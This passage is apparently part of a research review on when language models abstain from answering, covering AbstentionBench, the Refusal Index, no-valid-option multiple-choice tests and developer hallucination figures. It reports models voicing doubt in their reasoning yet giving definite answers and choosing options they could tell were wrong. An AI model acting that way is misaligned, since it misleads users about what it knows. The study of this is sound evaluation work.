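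The datasets cover six situations: questions that nobody has settled, false premises, facts that may have changed since the model's training, matters of opinion, missing details and unclear intent. In one question with a missing detail, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Most of these questions are unanswerable, or at least have no single correct answer, so the benchmark provides little information about questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. A correctness filter also removes those questions from the data.

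A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The team's definition of abstention includes caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so the benchmark probably counts some hedged answers as abstentions.

The team tested 20 models, which are now several generations old. They focused on recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same recall. On questions about recent events, more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining.

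The team then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were fine-tuned from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. They did worse on all the datasets, including the mathematics and science questions that resemble their training data.

The two models in each pair have the same architecture and pre-training, but the reasoning model also learned to write much longer responses, from different examples and in a different format. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of fine-tuning can reduce abstention, but not which part of it is responsible.

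Cutting s1.1's reasoning short is unlikely to explain its low recall. The team let the model reason for between 512 and 4,096 tokens before forcing a final answer. With more tokens, accuracy rose, while recall stayed flat on the altered grade-school problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort.

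The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kim and colleagues found that rewarding verified answers made one model express more doubt in its reasoning. Models may therefore continue to express doubt in their reasoning, or even express more of it, while abstaining less often in their final answers.

### One model family, stage by stage

The best evidence from released models about verified-answer training comes from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe with a published checkpoint after each stage. The stages are ordinary fine-tuning, training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with PPO on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. *AbstentionBench* measured how each stage changed recall, relative to a Llama 3.1 base model.

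Recall tended to improve during fine-tuning and preference training in most of the six situations. The exception was questions with missing details, where recall fell sharply, as noted earlier. The team suggests this may be because the training data lacked such questions. After the final stage, which rewarded verified answers, recall was lower than after preference training. Results at 70 billion parameters were consistent with those at 8 billion.

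Each checkpoint comes directly from the one before, so pre-training and earlier post-training can't explain the final drop. On their version of the same benchmark, Li and colleagues also measured a loss after reinforcement learning. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the clear-cut reward is responsible, but neither study changed only the reward. The last stage of Tülu also focused on mathematics and checkable instructions, so the choice of training questions may have contributed to the drop.

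The team also wrote a system prompt that describes when a model should abstain. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision, so prompting can make up part of the deficit without training.

### Measuring where a model abstains

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, argue that an abstention rate is a poor measure of honesty because a prompt can make a model abstain more often without making it better at telling which questions it can't answer. Their alternative, the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation between a model's chance of abstaining on a question and its chance of being wrong if it answers. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on harder questions and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to difficulty.

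A single response doesn't reveal either probability, so they run the test twice. In the first run, the model may abstain. In the second, it has to answer the questions it abstained on. They then treat abstaining and being wrong as events that happen when two normally distributed variables pass a threshold, and find the correlation ρ that best fits the counts. The index is

(6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

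Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. When it has to answer those 30, it gets 24 wrong, for a total of 44 wrong answers. If it had abstained on 30 questions at random, about 13 of them would have been questions it gets wrong. The actual figure of 24 gives an index of about 0.7.

Pan and colleagues changed the system prompt to make five models more or less cautious, then compared the most and least cautious settings. The index changed by 0.07 on average, while accuracy changed by −0.80 and an F-score that combines accuracy with abstention changed by −0.54, all as normalised differences. The average slightly understates how much the index changed, because rises and falls cancel out. The index rose by 0.42 for Gemma-3-12B and fell by 0.19 for one of the Qwen models, but it still changed less than the F-score for every model.

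Across 16 models and five datasets, a model's family was the strongest predictor of the index, regardless of size. This suggests that the developer's data and training methods matter, but models in the same family share so much that the filter's effect can't be isolated from this finding. The index can also miss a loss of abstention. If training on verified answers halved a model's chance of abstaining on every question, the index would stay the same because the ranking of questions would not change.

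### When no option is right

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and allowed models to answer "ABSTAIN" instead. The prompt included the scoring (+4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) and an instruction to abstain if no option was valid.

A model might pick a wrong option because it can't solve the problem, so Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly in all three runs when the correct option was included. The table shows six of the nine models they tested.

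| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Picked an invalid option, all questions | Picked an invalid option, questions it had always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

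Claude Sonnet 5 picked an invalid option on nearly a fifth of the problems it could reliably solve. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, because a model that works out an answer and doesn't find it among the options has good reason to reject them all.

The low figure for Qwen3-8B should be treated with some caution, because only about 77% of its responses in this test were usable. It abstained in 89% of those, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that the same released model rarely abstained on factual questions. The kind of question and the instructions can evidently matter as much as the model.

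The size of the penalty made almost no difference. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of L for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected score if the chance of being right is above L ÷ (4 + L). Penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 therefore give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. At those penalties, GPT-5-mini picked an invalid option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the problems it had always solved. A model that was nearly certain it was right or nearly certain it was wrong would behave the same at all three thresholds, so this result alone doesn't show that the models ignored the penalty. It is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' finding that models respond too weakly to stated penalties.

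The prompt's instructions mattered more. When the prompt stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be invalid, Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked an option on 31.2% of the problems it had always solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt did mention it. General advice to abstain when uncertain didn't reliably help, and it raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of picking an option from 41.1% to 48.2%.

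The results were worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked an invalid option on 42.2% of the questions it had always got right. Kim and Jung warn against comparing this set directly with the mathematics set, because the two differ in size and in the number of options.

One possible cause is training on multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which always rewards picking an option and never rewards rejecting the whole list. But Kim and Jung did not test any explanation based on training, and the developers of eight of these nine models release neither the weights nor the training data.

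### What developers and outside testers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card's results, gives figures for ECLeKTic, a dataset of deliberately hard questions in 12 languages. The answers to these questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and "unsure" on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it was right on about 33% of all questions and 73% of those it attempted.

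If a model abstains on more than half of a hard test, its training either preserved the habit of saying "I don't know" or restored it. This doesn't show that training on verified answers is harmless, because Anthropic's honesty training, the model's knowledge and the test's instructions could all contribute to the abstention rate.

The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that, according to OpenAI, the hallucination rate of its new model GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The model may know more, answer "I don't know" more often, or both. The article gives no abstention rate, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the fall.

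Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, reports three measures for its factual test, and any two of them are enough to calculate how often a model was right, wrong or neither. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The net score is the share correct minus the share wrong, with no penalty for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, whereas the rate used earlier was a share of all questions. "Neither" includes both abstentions and partly correct answers.

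| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), earlier version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |

The first two rows give results for Anthropic and Google models on the October 2026 version of the test. The third row, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, comes from results that Artificial Analysis published in the spring, before it removed questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the first two.

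Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October version, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Fable does better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, and Carbon does better if the penalty is larger. Fable left only about a tenth of the questions without a definite answer, while Mythos Preview, from the same developer, left more than half of ECLeKTic without one. The two tests differ in difficulty and instructions, so how often a developer's models decline to answer can vary from one test to the other.

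A low hallucination rate can be misleading because the rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%. In results from about August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without a reasoning mode. On the October version, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon wasn't among the top three for net score, so its net score was at most 46. It therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and gave no definite answer to at least about half.
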